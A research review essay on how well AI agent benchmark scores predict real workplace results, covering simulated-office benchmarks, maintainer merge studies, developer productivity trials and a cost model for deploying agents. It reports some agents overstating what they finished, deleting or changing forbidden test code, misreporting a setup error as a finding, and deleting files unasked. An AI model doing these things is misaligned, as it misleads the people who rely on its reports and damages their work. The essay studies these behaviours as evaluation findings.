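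Opus 5.5's final notes were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests. A colleague who relied on those notes would have handed on broken work. An ordinary single-prompt benchmark would not have shown the problem, because such benchmarks usually grade the work and not what the agent says about it. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade it.

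### Would complete instructions have helped?

Xuan also gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Their pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for Astra, but the models completed no more assignments than before.

It is surprising that the completion rate stayed at 8%. Astra's original results are what we would expect if each assignment had about five and a half independent requirements and Astra met each one 62.9% of the time (0.629^5.5 ≈ 0.08). Raising that chance to 79% should then have raised the completion rate to about 27%. Since it didn't, the extra passes must have come mainly in assignments where something else still failed.

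The most likely explanation is that most assignments contain at least one part that the agent can't do or doesn't finish, even when it knows what to do. Researchers analyzed Opus 5.5 in detail and found that it already knew about the requirement in 56% of the failed tests they could trace to one. It also stopped work in 49 runs with part of the assignment unfinished.

Another possible explanation is faulty tests, like those OpenAI found in older coding benchmarks, since a single faulty test can make an assignment impossible. An independent audit of a sample of the 101 assignments would help tell these explanations apart.

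The completion rate is also a harsh standard for one day's work. A human developer would probably need weeks to write and test 3,000 lines across 60 files in an unfamiliar project. So completing 8% of these assignments in eight hours doesn't mean Astra does 8% of what an employee would do in that time.

### Why one test gives 70% and the other 8%

ORGWorld's results show a large gap between the best model and most of the others, all scored the same way. In SWE-CoWork, the large gap is instead between two scores for the same model, one that gives credit for partial work and one that doesn't.

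The headline scores on ORGWorld (69.6%) and SWE-CoWork (7.9%) both come from all-or-nothing grading, so strictness alone can't explain the gap. The size of the work probably matters more. An ORGWorld day mixes routine duties with a project that colleagues help to complete, while a SWE-CoWork assignment requires a large piece of new software with no failing parts. The models that lead ORGWorld, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, are also newer than the SWE-CoWork leaders, Astra and Opus 5.5.

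Large projects outside software show the same pattern. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which agents work on projects that would last several weeks, with thousands of source files such as emails and meeting transcripts. Of the models tested, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

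Agents can also earn fairly good partial scores on narrower work while completing few of the tasks. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) cites a test by the payments company Stripe in which coding agents had to connect software to Stripe's payment system. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

### Do colleagues and rules keep the job human?

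Brand and Burnham may be right that the three benchmarks leave out much of the job, but these results, which weren't available in February, suggest they may be wrong that people will keep doing those parts. Fable 5.2 completed most of its ORGWorld days without supervision, and those days involved a handbook, colleagues and changes of plan. In SWE-CoWork, agents didn't finish more assignments when they no longer had to collect requirements from colleagues, so collecting requirements wasn't the main obstacle.

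The strongest models also cope well when someone else changes the work partway through. *SWE-Touch* (Vaughan, 2026) tested nine models on 200 bug-fixing tasks in which a user made conflicting edits to the code while the agent was working. Scores fell by an average of 7.7 points compared with undisturbed tasks, and the weakest model lost 16.5. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 1.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.3. Developers can presumably train models in simulated companies, much as they already do in simulated project folders, so the remaining weaknesses may not last long.

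The simulated colleagues are a weak point in this reply. *CoworkerBench* (2026) notes that ORGWorld's follow scripts written by the benchmark's makers. In SWE-CoWork, another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all 26. Real colleagues forget what they promised, misunderstand questions and sometimes have reasons not to help. They also remember who has wasted their time. Xuan didn't compare the simulated colleagues with real ones, so we don't know whether agents would get more or less help from real people.

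A success rate of 69.6% is also well short of what most employers would accept without supervision. On 17 of the 56 days, Fable 5.2 either failed to meet a responsibility or did something forbidden. Some of those failures may have been trivial and others serious, but the overall score counts them equally. A company would have to check every day's work to find the failures, which is close to the future Brand and Burnham described.

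Their point about evidence has held up better than their prediction that people will keep the planning and coordination. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 84.2% on APEX-Agents 1.1 and 55.4% on ORGWorld. The two tests contain different work, so the 29-point difference doesn't measure how much harder tasks become when they involve colleagues. But anyone who had read the first score as the share of an office job that the model could do alone would have been much too optimistic. The prediction looks less secure than it did in February, though only results from real workplaces could refute it.

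### Testing what workers want to hand over

If AI takes over parts of jobs before whole jobs, it matters which parts benchmark makers choose to test. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *JobBench* that the makers of existing benchmarks choose badly. They object that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use work selected for its economic value and measure whether an agent can deliver it alone, which makes replacing workers the natural goal. They would rather test the duties that workers want to delegate.

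They started from an existing survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to take over each duty of their occupation. They kept occupations with an average rating above 3, ranked them by total wages and chose 35. Experts then helped turn the duties that workers most wanted AI to take over into 130 tasks.

For reporters, one of those duties is checking facts against source documents. A GDPval task for reporters provides a packet of sources and requires an edited article. The JobBench task requires the agent to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits and identify the communities most at risk. A reporter who left this checking to the agent could still write the story.

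The grading follows the chain of reasoning behind each conclusion. A task has 35.6 yes-or-no criteria on average, grouped into chains, and an agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. If *wᵣ* is the weight of chain *r*, and *zᵣ* is 1 when the agent meets all its criteria and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

s = Σ wᵣzᵣ / Σ wᵣ

An agent that reaches the right figure by a wrong method therefore gets no credit for that chain, but it can still earn credit for the others. In May 2026, the top score on the harder half of the tasks was 45.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. That figure is an average of these partial scores, not the share of tasks completed.

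JobBench still relies partly on economic value, despite arguing for a break with it, because it used total wages to help choose which occupations to include. It also leaves out most of what ORGWorld and SWE-CoWork add. The agent gets one set of instructions, a folder of files and 60 minutes, with nobody to ask. Workers' wishes are also only one guide to what a company should delegate. People may want to get rid of a tedious check that protects their clients. Enjoyment or fear for their jobs may also make them want to keep a duty that AI already does well.

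Still, the choice of tasks makes a low score more useful. If an agent fails at fact-checking, reporters learn that they can't yet hand over a task they want to delegate, which helps them more than hearing that AI can't replace a reporter. Li and colleagues also expect workers to be more satisfied and productive when agents score higher. To test that, someone would have to give the agents to people in these 35 occupations and ask them again after a few months.

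## Where test scores and workplace results have both been measured, do they agree?

With benchmark scores and workplace results for enough AI systems, researchers can check whether the systems that score higher also do better at work. The workplace result might be how many cases a team closes or how much of the work a client accepts. Researchers could also compare occupations to see whether AI changes jobs the most where it scores best. There seems to be no published study of either kind for GDPval, APEX-Agents or the Remote Labor Index. Several studies come fairly close, and the best of them are about software.

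### What work samples predict about people

Psychologists have compared people's test scores with their job performance for decades. In a work-sample test, an employer gives applicants a small piece of the job and scores the result. Researchers later compare the scores with supervisors' ratings of the people who were hired. In a 1998 review, Schmidt and Hunter put the average correlation at 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Roth, Bobko and McFarland put it at 0.33 in a 2005 review.

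If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation *r* gives the chance that the higher scorer of two applicants is also the better worker:

P = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

When people take a test made up of tasks from the job, their scores predict their work performance only moderately well. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.33, the higher scorer of two people has a 61% chance of being the better performer. If it is 0.54, the chance is 68%. Employers still find such tests useful because a small advantage adds up over many hires.

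The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Hua and colleagues cite the psychologist Samuel Messick's argument that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test. Employers use work samples to rank applicants, but news reports used APEX-Agents to conclude that even the best system wasn't good enough, which is a claim about its level of performance. If every model did half as well at work as on a test, the correlation would be 1, but anyone who took the scores literally would expect twice the performance the models delivered at work.

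Abilities also tend to go together in people. An applicant who can build a valuation can almost certainly remember an instruction from that morning, so the employer doesn't need to test for it. Assuming the same of an AI model is much riskier. Hiring studies cover hundreds of applicants, but there are only a few leading AI models, and the newer ones are better at nearly everything. Test scores and workplace results would therefore rise together over time even if the test had little to do with the job.

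Finally, a model usually works with a person, so the result at work depends on both of them.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

The closest thing to properly paired test scores and workplace results comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. On SWE-bench Verified, a bug fix succeeds if it passes hidden tests. In a real open-source project, a maintainer also reads the fix and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models as if they were ordinary submissions. The maintainers didn't know which fixes came from AI.

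The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. For each AI model, METR therefore divided the share of bugs for which maintainers would merge the model's fix by 68%. The adjusted share was, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

By METR's counts, the five models produced 265 fixes that passed the tests for 95 bugs, so their average score was about 56%. Subtracting 35 points leaves about 21% that maintainers would merge. Maintainers would therefore have accepted just under 40% of the AI fixes that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from only 47 fixes. At the ends of that range, the adjusted gap would be about 18 or 30 points, so error in the human baseline can't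 explain the whole gap.

Maintainers rejected many fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. But some fixes that had passed the tests didn't solve the problem, or broke other code. Models with nearly the same score could also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 bugs and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found GPT-5's code substantially worse.

Failing the tests was much more informative. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed, covering 27 bugs, and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid fix. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench tasks it examined. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are bound to be common, and even a faulty test can correctly reject a wrong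 fix.

So for these older models, fixes that failed the tests were usually no good, and fixes that passed often weren't good enough either. But the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be quite different today.

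It isn't clear whether the gap was growing. The benchmark score rose about 10 points a year faster than the merge rate. But when METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference was about 4 points a year, with a very large margin of error. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the merge rate rose faster than the score.

### Developers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI saves developers time, which reviewing finished code can't show. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

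At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified without help, so the slowdown is the clearest case of a poor workplace result despite a respectable benchmark score. METR says its merge study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If maintainers would accept only about half of the code that passes, models scoring 40% to 52% would produce acceptable code for only about 20% to 26% of tasks, and developers would still have to read the rest to find out that it isn't good enough.

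METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers both unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

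This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose developers withhold from the trial a fifth of their tasks, on which AI would halve the time, and AI saves 4% on the rest. If all tasks take equally long without AI, the true average saving is about 13%, but the trial would report 4%. METR estimated an overall speedup of 6%. An independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for an explanation of this modest figure and found speedups from 5% to 25%, depending on the task and developer. Deliberately favouring high estimates could raise the average to 20%.

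Some developers' reported times were also doubtful, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some did different tasks when they had AI, or wrote more documentation. In a later survey, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased people's speed and the value of their work, since the two can easily differ. METR regards surveys as cheap but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions. Data from ordinary use cover far more tasks, but people choose when to use AI, which causes the same problem as in the trial.

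In software, benchmark scores and workplace results have moved in the same direction. By February 2026, when METR published its second set of results, the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier. But while the benchmark record rose by roughly 30 points, the change in how much AI helped developers could have been anywhere from negligible to large.

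Figures on how much code AI writes don't help much with this question. METR mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made about 4% of commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. That is a lot of code, and it shows that developers find the agent worth using, but it doesn't measure how many of those changes a careful maintainer would have accepted or how long the same work would have taken without AI.

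### Do better models make professionals faster?

The economist Ali Merali's experiments come closest to the design of a hiring study, because they compare many models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with no model. For each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model, translators worked 12.3% faster, earned 16.1% more per minute and got grades 0.18 standard deviations higher.

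In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) gave each of more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people needed by 8%. Merali attributes 56% of the gain to more computation and 44% to better algorithms.

These results are good evidence that general progress in AI makes professionals more productive, but only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because Merali related productivity to computation and time, not test scores. If professionals' task times had fallen by 8% a year from August 2024 to February 2026, they would have dropped by only about 12%, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% to 80.9%. A large rise in scores can easily save only a modest amount of time, because a person still has to read the request, check the answer and decide what to do with it, however good the model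 is.

Merali also found that people gained much more on analytical tasks than on agentic ones, where the model had to use tools. Mercor's benchmarks show the same difference. TechInformed, a technology news site, noted in January 2026 that the best model scored 67% on Mercor's older test, which needs no tools, while no agent scored above 25% on APEX-Agents. So for consulting and similar work, benchmark scores and productivity gains were both lower on tasks that required tools. This is only one comparison, with different tasks and models on each side, but it gives some support to the low APEX-Agents scores.

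Results also depend on the user's skill. In the translation experiment, less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones, so a single benchmark score can't predict the result for both groups. This difference may help explain why the developers in METR's study, who knew their projects extremely well, got so little from AI in early 2025.

### Useful assistants with low scores

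Some of the largest benefits in real workplaces came from models that would fail almost any current benchmark. *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026), by the analyst firm Frontier, summarises a study of 5,172 customer support workers who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. Less experienced workers gained the most. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, which dates from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and nobody would have expected it to handle a customer's case alone.

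The assistant suggested replies, and a support worker decided whether to send them. A weak suggestion took only a few seconds to read, while a good one saved a new employee from having to look something up. A test of the model working alone would not have measured this benefit.

Frontier also describes a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which one person with AI did as well on product innovation problems as a two-person team without AI.

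Access to a capable assistant doesn't necessarily change a job, though. In an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 organisations, active users spent about two hours less per week on email, but the researchers found no sign that they had shifted to different kinds of work. Their employers may have found the benefit hard to notice.

### One employer's standard

Epoch AI's experiments with its own work fall between a benchmark and a real job. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to hand his tasks to the best agents available, and the agents failed every task. In a post for Epoch AI, he suggested that people in other jobs try the same exercise and repeat it as models improve.

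The October test by Hong, Burnham and Bye expanded this to 11 tasks in five areas. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each of six models got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. The leading models met an average of 65% of the criteria, but Hong and colleagues count every task as failed because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

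A model's abilities can be very uneven. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. Most human researchers able to set up the experiment would have noticed the mistake.

GPT-6 Astra was joint first at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In November, Hong tested the index's new leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and they didn't meet the standard either. The index was more useful for ranking models. Astra was near the top on both the index and Epoch's work, and open-weight models (which anyone can download) did worse than the leading closed ones.

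Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. This is the most complete pairing of a test result with a workplace result in any of these studies, because a model passed a test on a real task and the employer changed how it did the work. Removing the task also made the models' results look slightly worse. If every task counts equally, adding it back as a full pass would raise the average from 65% to about 68%.

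Hong and colleagues think this could explain why benchmark scores have improved faster than the economy. In their view, when a model meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and correct the errors, so the employer sees a large benefit only when the model can do the whole task. But in the customer support study, an assistant that never finished a task alone still made people 15% more productive, which suggests a limit to this explanation.

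### Did office work change when scores rose?

In January 2026, the TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana described the slow change in white-collar work as one of the biggest mysteries in AI, and suggested that the APEX-Agents results helped explain it. By November, the best score had risen from 24% to 84%, partly because Mercor had revised the test. If low ability had been holding AI back, office work should have begun to change faster.

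The article was roughly right about the overall picture. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 American firms, covering 4.6 million workers when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It groups occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could affect. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth.

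But the difference was much bigger among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Over almost three and a half years, that is a fall of about 12% and a rise of about 7%. Young software developers and customer service workers were among those affected. This age group made up only 7.4% of the sample, so the change barely affects the totals.

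Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring. The Stanford lab cites Danish research that found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study attributes the fall to remote work. Several studies of total employment find no effect from AI.

If AI did cause part of the fall, the low APEX-Agents score is a poor guide to AI's effects on jobs. The gap between young workers in different occupations had opened well before January 2026, when the best agent still failed three-quarters of the tasks. In that case, employers apparently didn't need an agent that could do the whole job to start hiring fewer juniors.

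One of the lab's results does suggest that tests of independent work measure something relevant. Young workers' employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where people tended to delegate whole tasks to Claude, but there was no clear relationship where people mostly worked through tasks with it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that in January, Anthropic's analysis of 2 million conversations found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. That could change if agents get better at finishing tasks alone.

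Stanford's figures can't show whether it has, because the payroll data end in April 2026 and the wider indicators in May, when APEX-Agents scores had only begun to rise. At that point, productivity growth across the economy showed no break from recent years. Of 12 possible signs that AI was transforming the economy, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two, the share of income going to the owners of capital, had already been rising for a long time. More people said they used AI at work than in earlier years, but some recent surveys found a decline.

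Later evidence is more limited. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. According to TechInformed, a working paper by Anthropic economists in March had similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, and tentative signs of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25.

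The accounts from before and after most of the rise in scores are similar, which is weak evidence against the idea that low scores were the main obstacle. Interviews at companies that already use Claude, conducted by the company that sells it, can't measure how fast the wider economy is changing. Firms also take time to buy a system, test it and reorganise around it, so models from autumn 2026 may not have had much effect yet. The interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles, which higher benchmark scores would not speed up.

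The explanation had a weakness from the start, because it depended on which benchmark people looked at. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on about 74% of GDPval comparisons, so the explanation did not work for that benchmark.

TechInformed drew a more careful conclusion from the same APEX-Agents results. It contrasted the results with Elon Musk's claim that AI could already do half or more of white-collar jobs, and expected companies to benefit more from AI that did parts of a job and left a person to check the work. That expectation fits the studies of customer support workers and consultants, and would have been a sensible basis for planning in 2026.

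### Which results carried over?

The table sorts the closest available pairs of test scores and workplace results. MMLU is an exam, not a workplace benchmark, but it gives some idea of how weak GPT-3 was.

| Work | Test result | Result at work | Did the test result carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes that failed SWE-bench tests | Failure | A valid fix for 1 of 27 bugs | Yes |
| Consulting and analysis with tools | Under 25% on APEX-Agents | Smaller gains than on analysis without tools | Partly |
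| Customer support with GPT-3 | 43.9% on MMLU | 15% more issues resolved per hour | No, the result was better |
| Bug fixes that passed SWE-bench tests | Success | Maintainers would merge just under 40% | Only partly |
| Experienced developers, early 2025 | 40% to 52% on SWE-bench Verified | 19% more time per task | No, the result was worse |
| Epoch's work, November 2026 | Top of a general index | Standard not met | No, the result was worse |
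| Basic charts at Epoch | Success | Epoch partly automated the task | Yes |

Test failures best predicted failures at work when the AI had to finish the task alone, as it did on the test, and were least predictive when a person could use the good parts of its work and ignore the rest. High scores were less reliable in both situations, because someone still had to find the errors that the test didn't detect.

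This pattern rests on very few cases, most of them about software. For banking and corporate law, which make up two-thirds of APEX-Agents, there seem to be no public results from firms using models with known scores. There also seem to be none for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the obvious outcome to measure would be whether paying clients accepted the work. It is therefore unknown how well a model's score on either benchmark predicts its performance at work, if at all.

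An easy first step would be to check whether employment has changed most in the occupations where models score highest. GDPval covers 44 occupations, and Stanford's payroll data cover more than 730. But GDPval has only 30 tasks per occupation, which gives each occupation's score a margin of error of about 18 points, and only five of those tasks are public. Employment also depends on much more than AI, so this comparison could easily miss a real relationship.

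Merali's design would be stronger if researchers also recorded each model's benchmark score. But with 13 models, a correlation must be at least 0.55 to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.33, the more recent figure for work samples in hiring, would need about 36 models to reach significance. Researchers would also need to include models from the same period with different scores, to separate the effect of the score from that of general progress.

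Companies may already have better data. Many switch models several times a year, and a call centre that records how many cases its staff resolve per hour could compare the weeks before and after each switch. If it switched one team at a time, the teams still using the old model would show what would have happened without the switch.

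## What does a low score imply for a decision to deploy?

A company deciding whether to use an agent usually has a benchmark score but no workplace results. To use the score, it also needs to know how long the agent's work takes to check and how much a missed mistake would cost. A rough calculation with those figures shows that, depending on the work, an agent with a 24% pass rate can be worth using and one with an 84% pass rate can be a bad choice.

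### The expected cost of trying the agent first

Suppose an expert gives each task to the agent, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the review finds a failure. In hours of the expert's time, the expected cost per task is

cost = a + r + (1 − p)(1 − m)H + (1 − p)mL

- *a* is the cost of the attempt, including writing the instructions.
- *r* is the cost of the review.
- *p* is the agent's pass rate.
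- *m* is the share of failures that the review misses.
- *H* is the cost of doing the task by hand.
- *L* is the loss from a missed failure.

The third term covers failures that the expert catches and redoes, and the fourth covers those the expert misses. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a worker spends effort checking the AI's output and redoes the task after finding an error. The agent is worth using when the terms add up to less than *H*.

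Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, about the length of an APEX-Agents task, and an agent's attempt takes 18 minutes (0.3 hours) to review but adds no other time or expense. If the review catches every failure and a person redoes the failed tasks by hand, the expected time per task is 0.3 + 2(1 − p) hours, where p is the pass rate. This is less than two hours once p exceeds 15%. An agent that passes 24% of tasks would save about 11 minutes per task on average, and one that passes 84% would save about 83 minutes.

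If the review misses one failure in ten, the 24% agent saves time on average only if each missed failure loses less than about 4.4 hours. For the 84% agent, the limit is about 88 hours. The table shows the expected hours per task for different losses, compared with two hours by hand.

| Pass rate | Missed failure costs 3 hours | 20 hours | 200 hours | Agent pays if the loss is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
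| 24% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 16.9 | 4.4 hours |
| 84% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 88 hours |
| 99% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1,682 hours |

So the 24% agent might be worth trying for a list of possible acquisition targets that a banker will review anyway. The 84% agent could draft most internal reports, but not the final figures for a bid if an error would make the firm lose five weeks of work.

When a mistake does little harm, reviewing the agent's work can take more time than it saves. Catching a failure saves *L* − *H*, so with the 84% agent, skipping the review saves time on average if a missed failure loses less than about four hours.

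At high pass rates, a difference of a few percentage points greatly changes the largest loss at which deployment still breaks even. Within the margin of error that Mercor gives for the 84.2% score on APEX-Agents, that loss ranges from about 67 to 130 hours.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

If reviewing a task takes as long as doing it, the agent can't save time at any pass rate. A lawyer who wants to know whether a memo has missed an exception may have to repeat the research. In the example, a 90-minute review would raise the threshold from 15% to 75%. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) also distinguishes copying fields from a document, which is quick to check, from work that relies on judgement.

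The formula overestimates the time needed when failures are easy to fix. If correcting the agent's failed attempts took one hour on average instead of two, the 24% agent would take 1.06 hours per task with perfect review, about half the time of working by hand. All-or-nothing benchmarks don't distinguish these near misses from useless work.

Experts may miss more than 10% of an agent's failures. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which peer reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors planted in manuscripts. If an expert missed 70% of the 84% agent's failures, the break-even loss per missed failure would fall from 88 hours to 14. An expert at work might do better than these reviewers, partly because failed work often contains several errors and the expert needs to find only one to reject it.

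A longer review can reduce the miss rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with checking time. If 18 minutes leaves 10% of failures undetected, 36 minutes leaves 1%. Doubling the review takes the 84% agent with an 88-hour loss from breaking even to saving nearly an hour on a task, but it makes the 24% agent with a 4.4-hour loss slower than working by hand. Extra reading also won't reveal every error, especially if the reviewer doesn't know which figure the client wanted.

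People may also check less when they trust the agent more. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This is only indirect evidence about people, but a firm that relaxes its checks because of a high benchmark score could lose much of the benefit.

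Finally, the formula assumes that experts never make mistakes. If their work contains equally costly errors more than about 1.9% of the time, using the 84% agent with a 10% miss rate leaves fewer errors than having an expert work alone. A high cost of error would then be a reason to use the agent. The same would be true of the 24% agent only if experts were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

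### GDPval's own estimate

Patwardhan and colleagues used the same calculation for GDPval but left out missed errors. On the 220 published tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and reviewing the model's version took 109 minutes. Trying a model therefore saved time only if it won more than about 27% of comparisons.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup without review | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until acceptable |
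|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a professional, but the speedup fell to 1.12× once review and rework were included. GPT-4o would have slowed people down. Lijo points out that even a perfect model with GPT-5's running time couldn't exceed a 3.6× speedup, because someone still has to read every result. If review times stayed the same, GPT-5.4's 83% win-or-tie rate would give a speedup of about 2.2×.

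The last column assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. On APEX-Agents, the model that led in January failed all eight attempts on most tasks, so retrying would often have wasted the reviewer's time. By contrast, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review the next attempt faster.

The win rate is also a stricter standard than many employers need. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic. If an expert had redone only that share of the losing work, GPT-5's speedup would have been about 2.2× instead of 1.12×.

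About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, including wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of such mistakes. GPT-5 saved about 44 minutes per task, and about 1.8% of its results were catastrophic. If experts missed one in ten of these, the saving would disappear once each missed catastrophe did damage equivalent to more than about 400 hours of work.

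*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for agents to have mostly harmless failures and a few disasters. *L* should therefore be the average loss over all missed failures, including the disasters. Using the loss from a typical failure instead could make *L* far too low.

### Passing once and passing every time

Two agents with the same pass rate can be different to work with. One might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, while the other has a 70% chance of succeeding on each task. A firm can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but it has to check everything the second one does.

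Bennett and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra passed 56.3% of the tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 on all four runs, the highest Pass^4 of any model. Its single-run score was at most 68.6%, the highest of any model at the time, so at least 82% of its successful runs were on tasks that it passed every time.

One good result still proves little on many tasks. Bennett and colleagues saw models search the project's messages for a missing detail in one run and not in the next, so a manager who tried the agent once might see only the good run.

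This problem appears even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer within a few minutes, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer each variant correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

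GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, so the gap between the two models grew from under 7 points on single answers to 29 points on groups. Opus 5.5 would have passed only about 23% of groups if its errors had been independent. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions they got wrong on every try, and half from questions they sometimes got right.

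Running an agent twice and comparing the answers is therefore a useful but incomplete check. The reviewer can look for mistakes where the answers differ, but the comparison can't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time.

Reliability can also lag behind average scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability had improved less than accuracy, rising moderately on a customer service benchmark but hardly at all on GAIA, a test for general assistants. The results date from February, so they don't cover today's leading models.

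### Damage alongside a correct answer

An agent can give the right answer and still do harm along the way. In the original APEX-Agents study, Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files without being asked to in 36 of 30,720 runs. GPT-5.2 made 21 of those runs, or about one in every 183 of its runs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did not delete any files.

The cost formula needs another term for this kind of damage, because it can happen whether or not the agent passes. In the two-hour example with perfect review, GPT-5.2's 23% pass rate would save about 0.16 hours per task. At its rate of deletions, that saving would disappear if each deletion took more than about 29 hours to fix. With good backups, fixing one would probably take much less time. A firm can also give the agent a copy of the files to work on, which might help more than switching to a model with a slightly better score.

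*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) graded agents on both correctness and safety in 100 everyday tasks based on requests to personal assistants. A safety criterion might require an agent to keep private information out of an email. Agents failed at least one safety criterion on 17.1% of 84,600 attempts. Even among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed on safety, and a benchmark that graded only correctness would have passed them.

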